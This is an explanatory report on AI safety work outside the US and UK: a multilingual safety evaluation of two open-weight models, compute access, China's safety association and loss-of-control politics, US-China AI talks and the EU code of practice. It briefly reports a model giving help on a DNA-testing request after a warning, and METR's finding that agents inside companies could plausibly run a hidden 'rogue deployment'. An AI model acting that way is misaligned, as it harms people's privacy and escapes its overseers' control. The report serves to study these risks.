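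### The same requests in ten languages

The network of government AI safety institutes began its joint testing with a small pilot before its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the next exercise, which concerned languages (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). The United States was not among the nine participants, but a British body still helped to run the test.

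*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots. The English test set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. The institutes produced more than 6,000 new translations, though some languages received only part of the set. The ten languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

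Singapore's institute gave the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and a third model graded the answers. Native speakers then graded them again, and their grades replaced the model's wherever the two differed. An acceptable answer had to be relevant as well as safe. The results identify the models only as A and B.

Safeguards can be weaker in some languages than in English, although every language stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. The choice of model mattered about as much. On average, 85.1 percent of model A's answers were acceptable and 73.7 percent of model B's, a gap of 11.4 percentage points. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 percent below the best other language for one model and 14 percent below it for the other.

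The automated grader was a poor substitute for human annotators in six of the ten languages, where it disagreed with them on more than 5 percent of answers.

| Language | Answers on which grader and humans disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

Usually the model had warned the user and then helped anyway, and the grader had passed the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on hair from a named person. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but explained what the test would need. The grader passed this answer, but the human annotator failed it.

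Errors of this kind make a model look safer than it is, and they are large enough to hide the differences between languages that the institutes wanted to measure. If a grader is wrong about almost a fifth of Japanese answers, a developer who relies on it could easily miss a gap of 10 percent between Japanese and English. Human grading has weaknesses too. Most languages had few annotators, who sometimes changed their minds about the same answer, and the results for each language come from a single run.

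Translation also caused problems. The Canadian institute, which handled Cantonese, found that translation software kept switching to Mandarin. Its staff wrote the prompts in Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts no longer tested for misuse. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a flat refusal, which would seem rude. A grader that looked only for the word "no" would miss many of these indirect refusals.

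This is good evidence that safety tests need people who know the language, but much weaker evidence that the testers need an office where most speakers of that language live. India did not take part in the exercise, yet the institutes found someone to check the Telugu answers. Canada could test Cantonese because Cantonese is one of the ten languages most spoken in Canadian homes. A company in San Francisco could hire such people too, though a government has more reason to pay for tests in a language its citizens speak. Australia used researchers from its national science agency to contribute well before its own institute opened, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

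The exercise included one mainly African language, Kiswahili, and one Indian language, Telugu. Models produced more invented or meaningless text in these two languages and Farsi than in languages with more training data. One Telugu question about a person's parents got an incoherent reply that drifted into English and a film star's biography. Kiswahili and Telugu cannot represent all the languages of Africa and India, but these results show a problem for the tests that Segun and colleagues want in more than 25 African languages.

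The annotators added a "not applicable" label for nonsense answers to dangerous requests, because nobody can tell from such answers whether the model's safeguards would have worked. A benchmark for a language with little training data probably has to measure fluency alongside safety, because a model gets better at giving harmful help as it becomes more fluent. Stephanie Kasaon, who helped write the African agenda, also worked on the practical difficulties of its proposal as a contributor to the network's exercise.

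Singapore has also tried an approach that depends less on translation. In late 2024, its media and technology regulator and the testing organisation Humane Intelligence held a red-teaming challenge, in which people try to provoke a model into failing, across several Asia-Pacific languages and cultures. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report* calls it the first of its kind. People who write their own requests can use local names, laws and insults from the start, but their results are harder to compare between countries because each group asks different things.

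### Computing power and access to models

Some differences between tests come from the resources available to the testers. In 2025, Shanghai AI Lab hosted models of up to 72 billion parameters itself, using eight Nvidia A100 chips. It tested DeepSeek's models and the largest version of Meta's Llama, all of them open-weight, through commercial online services.

The likely reason is memory, since Llama's 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format and eight A100s hold at most 640. A tester who uses an online service sees only the model's answers and cannot inspect its internal workings or retrain it. A shortage of chips can therefore make an open model almost as opaque as a closed one, which limits the research to questions that can be settled from answers alone, such as whether a model completes a hacking task.

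The Shanghai team's use of eight chips for one project does not establish a national shortage. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes the limits on China's computing power as real but says the industry is adapting to them. A university group in Cambridge might have no more hardware than the Shanghai team used, so this constraint depends at least as much on budget as on location.

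Relying on open-weight models shifts research towards experiments that change a model. For example, Liu and colleagues developed a way to train models to resist manipulation. It reduced the average shift in a model's opinions by 62 percent in the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and by 49 percent in the 32-billion-parameter version. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also on their list for testing, but they could not have retrained either model, so only OpenAI and Anthropic can find out whether the defence works in those products.

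Open models also make this kind of research easier to repeat. Japan and Australia reran part of the multilingual exercise on their own systems to see whether a different technical set-up changed the results. Anyone with the right hardware can repeat such a test years later, whereas a company can alter or withdraw a closed model at any time.

Open-weight models are also a local subject in China. Eight of the 13 open-weight models in the Shanghai lab's 2025 tests were Chinese, as were six of the seven in its 2026 update. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risks of such models. Five of its eight contributors work for Concordia AI and three for Z.AI, a Chinese developer that grew out of research at Tsinghua University. A developer cannot recall parameters once people have downloaded them, so the decision to release a model matters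 more when it is open-weight than when it is closed. Concordia's location gives it a partner, Z.AI, that has to make this decision repeatedly.

Early access to closed models is harder to replace. The Berkeley testing organisation METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and unpublished information on how the companies used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

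Shanghai AI Lab could use closed models only through the services that companies sell to customers. It could simulate a shutdown threat and observe how a released model responded, but it could not check what agents were doing inside OpenAI. The lab could therefore study only what a model might do, while METR, examining a similar risk, could also look at the conditions in which companies were already using their models. Few other groups in Berkeley have METR's access. Companies grant it to testers they trust, and being nearby probably helps but is not enough.

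Evaluators outside the hubs can also have an advantage. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited Chinese companies to register their models for safety tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates. A company that sells mainly in China has more reason to want a certificate from CAICT than one from METR.

These tests fit the prediction that outside organisations would rely more on open or already released models. Open-weight models made up 13 of the 18 models in Shanghai's first round, seven of the 13 in its second, and both models in the multilingual exercise. The closed models were all commercially available already. A proper comparison would need the same figures for a large number of groups in the hubs, many of which also test released models.

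### What a few prominent tests leave out

All of these tests come from large laboratories, well-connected organisations or governments, and all are available in English. They are prominent partly because they cover risks that readers in the hubs already follow. A team that tests medical advice in Amharic or checks a model against Chinese broadcasting rules is less likely to attract attention abroad. This selection therefore probably makes research done elsewhere look more like the hubs' research than it really is.

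The handful of Chinese projects here also cannot represent the thousands of Chinese safety articles in ETO's count. Even these few overlap, since Concordia helped write Shanghai AI Lab's framework. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), another Chinese test suite for frontier risks, lists five institutions, but one of its authors, Zeng Yi, belongs to all five, so someone counting institutions could mistake one team for several.

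The bias also makes some organisations seem to be missing. Technical groups in Prague and Argentina do not appear among these tests because they work on other kinds of problem, and many organisations outside the hubs train people or advise governments and do not test models.

Researchers could get a fairer answer by randomly sampling safety papers from each country in CSET's open data, adding papers from Chinese-language journals, and hiding the authors' names and institutions. Readers would then record which risks, languages and models each paper tested, and guess where it came from. If they guessed no better than chance, outside groups would be running much the same experiments as the hubs.

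## Case history of access to policymakers in China

The Chinese laboratories and think tanks that test AI models also advise the state, often through the same few people. Their directors sit on standards committees, brief Communist Party leaders and speak at the government's annual AI conference in Shanghai. In February 2025, eight institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) to represent China abroad and advise the government. Over three years, loss of control over AI went from a subject of scientists' open letters to one that President Xi Jinping mentioned in a speech. The effect of this concern on what Chinese companies do is much harder to see.

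### A network in place of an institute

The idea of a Chinese AISI came partly from the British and American institutes announced at Bletchley. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to reconstruct what happened next. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national institute. The next month the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for five years, called for a system to supervise AI safety but did not specify which risks the system should cover.

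Several groups then competed to be China's AI safety institute (AISI). New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AISI. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and that September he showed the United Nations a slide that described a similar network as roughly equivalent to an AISI. When the international network of AISIs first met in November, China was not a member, although some Chinese experts attended. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) gives three explanations for China's non-membership that observers discussed in private: the bureaucracy was slow, the organisers wanted only like-minded governments, or Chinese officials feared announcing an institute and then not being invited.

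CnAISDA first appeared publicly on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. Its eight members are BAAI, CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab, Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and CCID, a research body under the industry ministry. Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is not a member, though the association lists Zeng as one of its experts. CnAISDA leaves model testing to its members, whereas the British AISI tests models itself.

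Competition before the launch probably best explains why the founders chose a network. Singer and colleagues argue that a network spared the government from choosing a winner among institutions that all had a claim. Each member kept its independence and gained standing from the joint name. The arrangement also left officials free to decide later whether to regulate frontier models, because it created no agency with power over companies whose growth the government wanted. The founders had precedents in Canada, France and India, which had already built their institutes out of existing bodies. Paul Triolo, writing for Asia Society, sees a broader pattern in which Beijing also relies on overlapping institutions in semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology. This explanation is compatible with the first, but it would make a network likely even without the rival bids.

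CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. The association's address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese, which Singer and colleagues think may reflect different priorities for foreign and domestic audiences.

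Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who became CnAISDA's main public champion, wrote that it had official support. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, publicly said the same. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), this was the first such confirmation by an official. His statement did not settle which department CnAISDA answers to.

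CnAISDA has had mixed success in its international role. It has brought well-known foreign scientists to its events, but China was still not listed as a member of the AISI network in 2026. American policy makes some contacts harder. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfer. Talking to BAAI remains legal, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* predicts that the listing will discourage it. Singapore, by contrast, has worked with BAAI on red-teaming.

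### Posts, committees and a conference

Many of the people behind CnAISDA could already reach officials. Xue Lan of Tsinghua advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the advisory body that issued ethical norms for AI in 2021. Zeng sits on a national committee on AI governance. Xi has praised Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only Turing Award winner, in a public letter. The association probably did more to make this access visible, especially to foreigners, than to create new access.

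State think tanks have the most direct access to policymakers because they belong to ministries. CAICT tests models, helps to write standards and collects companies' safety promises, so its staff meet both regulators and firms. CCID does much less work on AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be in the association to run its affairs or to speak for industrial development.

Researchers on standards committees help draft the documents that companies follow. On 20 March 2026, TC260 created a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab. Its four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre for evaluating information security. TC260 had previously handled AI safety in a group that also covered subjects such as quantum computing, according to Concordia AI's *AI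 Safety in China #26*.

A seat on such a committee may bring more influence over policy than a widely read article. Geopolitechs observes that much academic debate on AI governance seems to have little influence on policy, while China's internet regulator works through TC260. But the chair does not set the agenda alone. At the group's first meeting on 31 March, Zhou called for work to anticipate frontier risks and for countries to recognise each other's test results. The priorities that TC260 published four days later include agents, safety guardrails, personal data and chatbots that imitate people, but do not mention loss of control or weapons.

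Agents reached that list quickly because many people in China began using OpenClaw, a software agent that acts on a user's behalf, in early 2026. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February, and the emergency centre issued another in mid-March. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a title that drew more than a million views on one social network. TC260 drafted a guide to using the software safely and later published a 90-page report on agents, described in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Officials had acted within about two months on a risk that users could already encounter, faster than they had responded to years of expert warnings about more distant risks.

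The World AI Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai each July, brings these groups together with senior leaders. Premier Li Qiang opened it in 2024 and 2025. In 2025 CnAISDA ran the session on development and safety, the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on safety, and CAICT's head warned there about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Around the same time, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the 24-person Politburo, the Party's senior leadership. But safety remained a small part of the programme. Of more than 100 forums in 2025, Concordia AI counted 16 on AI safety and governance, up from 15 in 2024.

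Xi gave the keynote on 17 July 2026, his first at the conference. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). A leading AI safety researcher joked to Triolo that the passage on safety "could have been written by me". On 16 July, 29 countries had signed the agreement founding the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. No major Western democracy joined. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and the organisation's programme is mostly about access to AI.

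### Loss of control from expert letters to Xi's speech

The dates below show how one concern moved through these channels. The 2026 entry for Xi comes from DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on his speech.

| Date | Speaker or document | What it contained | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Ethical norms from the science ministry's advisers | AI should always be under human control | Singer and colleagues |
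| May and October 2023 | Chinese scientists sign two international statements | Risk of extinction; dangers of uncontrolled frontier development | Singer and colleagues |
| May 2024 | Yao and Xue help to write an article in *Science* | Possible irreversible loss of control over autonomous systems | Singer and colleagues |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA's launch document | Warning thresholds for catastrophic or existential risks | Singer and colleagues |
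| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | "Unprecedented" risks; monitoring and emergency response | Singer and colleagues |
| July 2025 | Zheng Nanning, who briefed that session, speaks at WAIC | Self-improving AI could exceed human control | Concordia AI |
| September 2025 | TC260's second safety framework | Growing concern about loss of control | Sheehan and Singer |
| February 2026 | CAICT's second safety benchmark | Loss of control and deception among the risks to test | Concordia AI |
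| July 2026 | Xi's speech at WAIC | His first known mention of loss of control specific to AI | DigiChina |

This order fits the view that experts persuaded the leadership. Zheng, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, is the closest thing to a direct link, because he briefed the Politburo three months before he gave his public warning. But that warning was his first public statement on frontier safety, and the official summary of the Politburo session does not show what he told the leaders about it. Government advisers had also adopted the principle of human control in the 2021 norms, two years before the international letters, so the letters cannot have introduced it.

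Progress in Chinese AI may also explain why the leadership became more concerned about safety. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, argues in the DigiChina forum that Chinese decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and took it more seriously as the models approached the frontier. If she is right, the leadership would have become worried anyway, and the experts supplied the words and proposals. Chinese models improved in the same years that expert warnings increased, so we can't separate their effects from the timing alone.

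Xi's words are as ambiguous as those in other Chinese texts on the subject. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out that "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thinks Xi's "loss of control" probably refers to AI systems that go wrong, but finds no clear sign that he shares the international safety community's concern about alignment. The foreign ministry's English summary of the speech uses only the older wording, that AI should always be "under human control". TC260's second framework uses "loss of control" even more broadly, in a warning about "loss of control over knowledge" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

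Government bodies have continued to take up the concern since July. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI's biological risks, shortly before TC260 published a third version of its framework.

### What the setting adds to the agenda

Chinese regulators addressed content security, which means keeping AI output within the state's limits on information, before catastrophic risk, and it still takes up much of their attention. China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes in 2022. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require safety assessments that check mainly for politically sensitive material. Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor to Asia Society's account of WAIC 2026, heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" in practice still meant security and control of information.

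Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, which helps officials and researchers to treat the two together. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab wrote on the regulator's website that TC260's second framework protected national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, China Daily reported. A researcher who wants officials to take extinction seriously can therefore present human survival as an extension of what they already protect. But work on human survival may then compete for attention with work on rumours and forbidden topics.

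The concern for social stability also extends to everyday harms. The second framework discusses emotional dependence on chatbots and AI's effects on employment, and warns that relying on AI could weaken people's ability to learn and create independently. Many researchers in London would accept these as real problems, even if they would class them as social policy.

Development is the most firmly established priority. The draft of the 2023 rules was more restrictive, but the final version gave development equal weight with safety. CnAISDA asks leading AI countries, in its launch document, to help others build infrastructure and test their systems. In her article on the launch, Fu Ying defended open-source models against Yoshua Bengio's warnings, arguing that openness makes faults easier to find. Her argument has technical merit, but it also suits China, whose companies release many of the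 leading open models.

### Limits on criticism and campaigning

Researchers who depend on the state for posts and laboratories have less room to oppose it. Singer and colleagues explain that university presidents are generally Party officials and that research priorities tend to follow national objectives. According to DigiChina, every member of CnAISDA is subject to state supervision. Shanghai AI Lab also has a conflict of interest because it builds frontier models and may evaluate those of its competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that the lab can demand models before their release or that its findings affect whether regulators approve them. The British AISI also lacks legal power over companies, but it does not sell a rival product.

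Some criticism is possible. Concordia named Tencent when it published a poor result for the company in its risk monitor. Two legal scholars at Tongji University have written that China lacks adequate ways to assess open-source models and track their spread, and have called for a permanent centre to do both. Other law professors have addressed extreme risks in proposals for a national AI law. These critics identify gaps and offer the government a way to fill them, but none disputes its right to decide or its wish for rapid development.

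Public campaigning plays almost no part in this history. Direct evidence about the limits on it is hard to find, but they are probably tight, because the Party strictly manages public information and a campaign to halt AI development would oppose a central economic policy. If MIRI had been based in Beijing, it could not easily have turned to campaigning as it did. A Chinese researcher who wanted a halt would have more reason to seek a place on a committee than to organise a protest.

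### Serious safety work or useful diplomacy?

Companies' promises are one way to check official language against conduct. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which developers promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for action. 01.AI and MiniMax signed in Paris in February 2025. AI Frontiers reported later that year that none of the three had fulfilled the commitments, though it called compliance patchy worldwide.

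In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed China's own version of the Seoul commitments, agreeing to test for severe threats, disclose models' limits and set up safety teams. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the wording was close to Seoul's. CAICT and an industry alliance released an updated version at CnAISDA's session in July 2025. Concordia AI lists the original 17 signatories plus Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE, but AI Frontiers found DeepSeek missing from the second round. Both can be right if the official website carried over the names from the first version.

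The public record does not show which of these companies kept the Chinese commitments. CAICT's website summarised 43 common practices, but the descriptions were too general to show what any one company did. American companies disclose more, but that does not make their safeguards adequate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks but criticises the lack of independent audits and of clear authority to make decisions.

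The best evidence that a company was serious about safety came from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. In August 2026 it delayed releasing the parameters of its GLM-5.3 model because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A developer gives up more by delaying a release than by signing a commitment. But the delay offers limited protection. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified the model once the parameters were public. Chinese authorities were also considering restrictions on exports of advanced models that summer, so the delay may have been politically useful too.

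The evidence is stronger among researchers. Yao told the Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would be "eliminated" if it did nothing about AI. Shanghai AI Lab has committed money and staff to tests for deception and self-replication, which no content rule requires. Public relations seems an unlikely explanation for all this, particularly since the speakers had established careers and took up the subject before the government did.

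The sceptical reading is more persuasive about the state's motives. Singer and colleagues, who believe the experts are sincere, still think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions. An association with an English website and no staff fits that purpose. In his speech, Xi called for human control in the same passage where he objected to "overstretching" national security, China's usual complaint about American technology controls. Graylin heard that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and mostly do not prioritise loss of control. Several people told him that American chip restrictions leave the laboratories less computing power for safety tests. That may be true, but the argument also serves their interest in buying chips.

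A government can support safety work for diplomatic reasons and still give serious researchers influence they would otherwise lack. The strongest evidence against the sceptics would be a rule that burdens Chinese developers, such as compulsory tests for loss of control before release. Xi's call for new laws makes such a rule more likely, and Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing and stricter rules on what companies can release.

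### Talks with the United States

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy specialists who wanted relief from export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A Biden-era official recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the Chinese government at first showed no interest, then saw little downside in talking. Later in 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Formal discussion of AI risks then stopped for two years.

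Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) collected proposals from Chinese specialists. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and preferred narrow measures, including exchanges on how to evaluate models and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted strict reciprocity and warned against using AI security to justify limits on open-source models or scientific exchange.

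The September summit in Washington produced something close to Xiao's list. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said possible subjects included AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Researchers from Concordia, two Tsinghua centres, the Carnegie Endowment and groups at Oxford had already held workshops on early warning and crisis coordination for AI incidents, one in July 2025 and another in Munich early in 2026. Their work may have contributed to the agreement, but a hotline between rivals is an old idea that officials could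 have reached without them.

Triolo told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a shared threshold for notifying each other. He suggested that technical staff could work through existing safety institutions. In China, that could give CnAISDA's members an operational role, which the association has so far lacked.

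Both sides have reasons to keep the talks narrow. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that Trump said in September he was "not looking to open it up" because the United States was ahead. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, predicted that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on safety and recommended a limited dialogue alongside maximum pressure through export controls. Such pressure would also deepen the grievance that Chinese officials brought to Geneva.

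On 10 November 2026 Bessent said he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Six days later the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). It is unclear whether officials also held the separate AI session planned for that month, or whether it included any safety researchers.

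## Case histories of access in the European Union, Canada, Singapore and African countries

Researchers outside the United States and United Kingdom have the best chance of changing what AI companies do when a government can turn their advice into binding rules. Of the four settings, only the European Union has a law that does this for frontier models. Canada has famous researchers and a government safety institute, but no general AI law. Singapore gains influence over international texts by hosting the meetings where experts write them. African governments and researchers take part in some international bodies, but most African states have little capacity to test models or regulate their developers.

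A group has access when officials or drafters hear its views, and influence when a text or budget changes as a result. Membership lists and published submissions are good evidence of access but poor evidence of influence, because several groups often ask for the same change and officials rarely explain whose request they granted.

### Drafting the European code of practice

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks" (risks of large-scale harm). The Act describes these duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice details how to fulfil them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that a company that does not follow the code must demonstrate compliance in some other way, which may take more time and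 effort. The extra duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations), so the code's safety chapter concerns only about 5 to 15 companies worldwide.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Drafting begins |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin |
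| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |

Independent experts appointed by the EU's AI Office chaired four working groups and wrote the drafts of the code, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names several of them. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on companies' internal risk management. Nuria Oliver of the ELLIS Alicante Foundation in Spain and the copyright scholar Alexander Peukert co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright. The fourth group dealt with risk assessment.

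Bengio works in Montreal, so a researcher did not need a European post to get one of the most influential roles in the process. His fame probably helped him more than his location. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reported that three members of the European Parliament had questioned the timing of the appointments and the chairs' international expertise, so some European politicians evidently wanted the drafters to look beyond Europe.

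By July 2025, 13 experts had produced the final text with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Not all stakeholders had the same access. Companies that provide models attended separate workshops with the chairs, as well as the working groups open to all participants. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justified the separate workshops on the grounds that the code was mainly addressed to these companies.

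IAPP's *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, from an association of privacy professionals, argued that the companies deserved a still larger role because they had the technical knowledge but made up only about 4 percent of the stakeholders. Headcount is a poor measure of access here, however, because a company in a small workshop with the chairs can explain its objections at length, while a charity in a working group has to compete with hundreds of other participants. National governments and the European Parliament also had separate access. The European Commission's timeline for December 2024 included a briefing for the member states' AI Board and an invitation for the chairs to appear before Parliament.

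### What European groups asked for

ALLAI, a small Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, had access to the process through Catelijne Muller, who was a selected expert and presented the organisation's views several times, according to its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). ALLAI also says that it actively contributed to the safety and security section.

ALLAI's *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024), sent to three of the working groups, began with the title and principles of the first draft. It pointed out that the original consultation had been about "trustworthy" general-purpose AI, but the final title does not include the word. This was a minor request, but it shows that a group can speak at several meetings and still not get what it asks for. ALLAI may have had more success with details of the safety section.

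Many European companies build products on models that American companies developed. In its *Code of Practice Position Paper*, the German appliedAI Institute for Europe objected that model developers would send their risk-management documents only to the AI Office. Companies building on the models would then know little about the developers' decisions, and might use AI less because of the uncertainty. This concern reflects Europe's place in the industry, and a safety group in San Francisco would have less reason to prioritise it. By August 2026 the AI Office had opened a channel through which these companies could report suspected breaches, but a company that cannot see the documents may not know what to report.

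SaferAI, the French risk-management group, is the hardest case to judge. Its founder, Siméon Campos, describes its published framework as an attempt to combine frontier AI practice with standard risk management. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) said that the code had since "largely improved upon" the framework. The similarity between the two suggests that SaferAI's ideas were circulating among the drafters, or that both drew on the same older methods from other industries. SaferAI's influence is easier to establish in the United Arab Emirates, where Campos says it helped write the technology company G42's risk framework.

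### Two provisions that changed

The London-based Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the third draft for covering a narrower range of risks than the first and apparently cutting protections for whistleblowers. But it welcomed one improvement on the second draft, a change that made it harder for companies to excuse themselves from independent external assessment.

The final code kept external testing but allowed exceptions. According to Kris Yotam's wiki's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory must have independent evaluators test its model unless the company can show that the model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies with the code, or that it cannot find a properly qualified evaluator. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, from a San Francisco coalition of companies and non-profit groups, praised the requirement and asked for more detailed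 guidance on tests before and after release.

It is unclear who persuaded the drafters to tighten the rule. Both organisations that welcomed the change are in hub cities, so it was not simply a European idea that the hubs opposed. Its main effect on European groups may come later, because a company can use the second exception only while qualified evaluators are scarce. Each European organisation that becomes qualified to test frontier models makes the exception harder to claim.

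By contrast, the third draft made it voluntary to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Politicians who had negotiated the AI Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they said they had never intended this and called it dangerous and undemocratic. Civil society groups also wrote to her. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) objected that the draft had also downgraded child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

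These politicians had better access than any research group, since they had written the law that the code was meant to apply. Yet they had to complain by letter, which suggests that much of the control over the details had passed to the expert drafters, and perhaps to the companies and officials who met them. The Commission still included threats to fundamental rights when it listed the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address in August 2026. The letters may have helped to keep these threats on the list, but so did the Act, which the code cannot override.

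### What the Commission can enforce

The AI Office has had formal powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by an American law firm, lists the main ones:

- demand information and documents;
- obtain access to a model in order to evaluate it;
- require a company to correct a fault or reduce a risk;
- in serious cases, have a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
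- impose a fine of €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI, and adds that evaluators may be able to examine source code. The British AISI, by comparison, depends on companies' goodwill.

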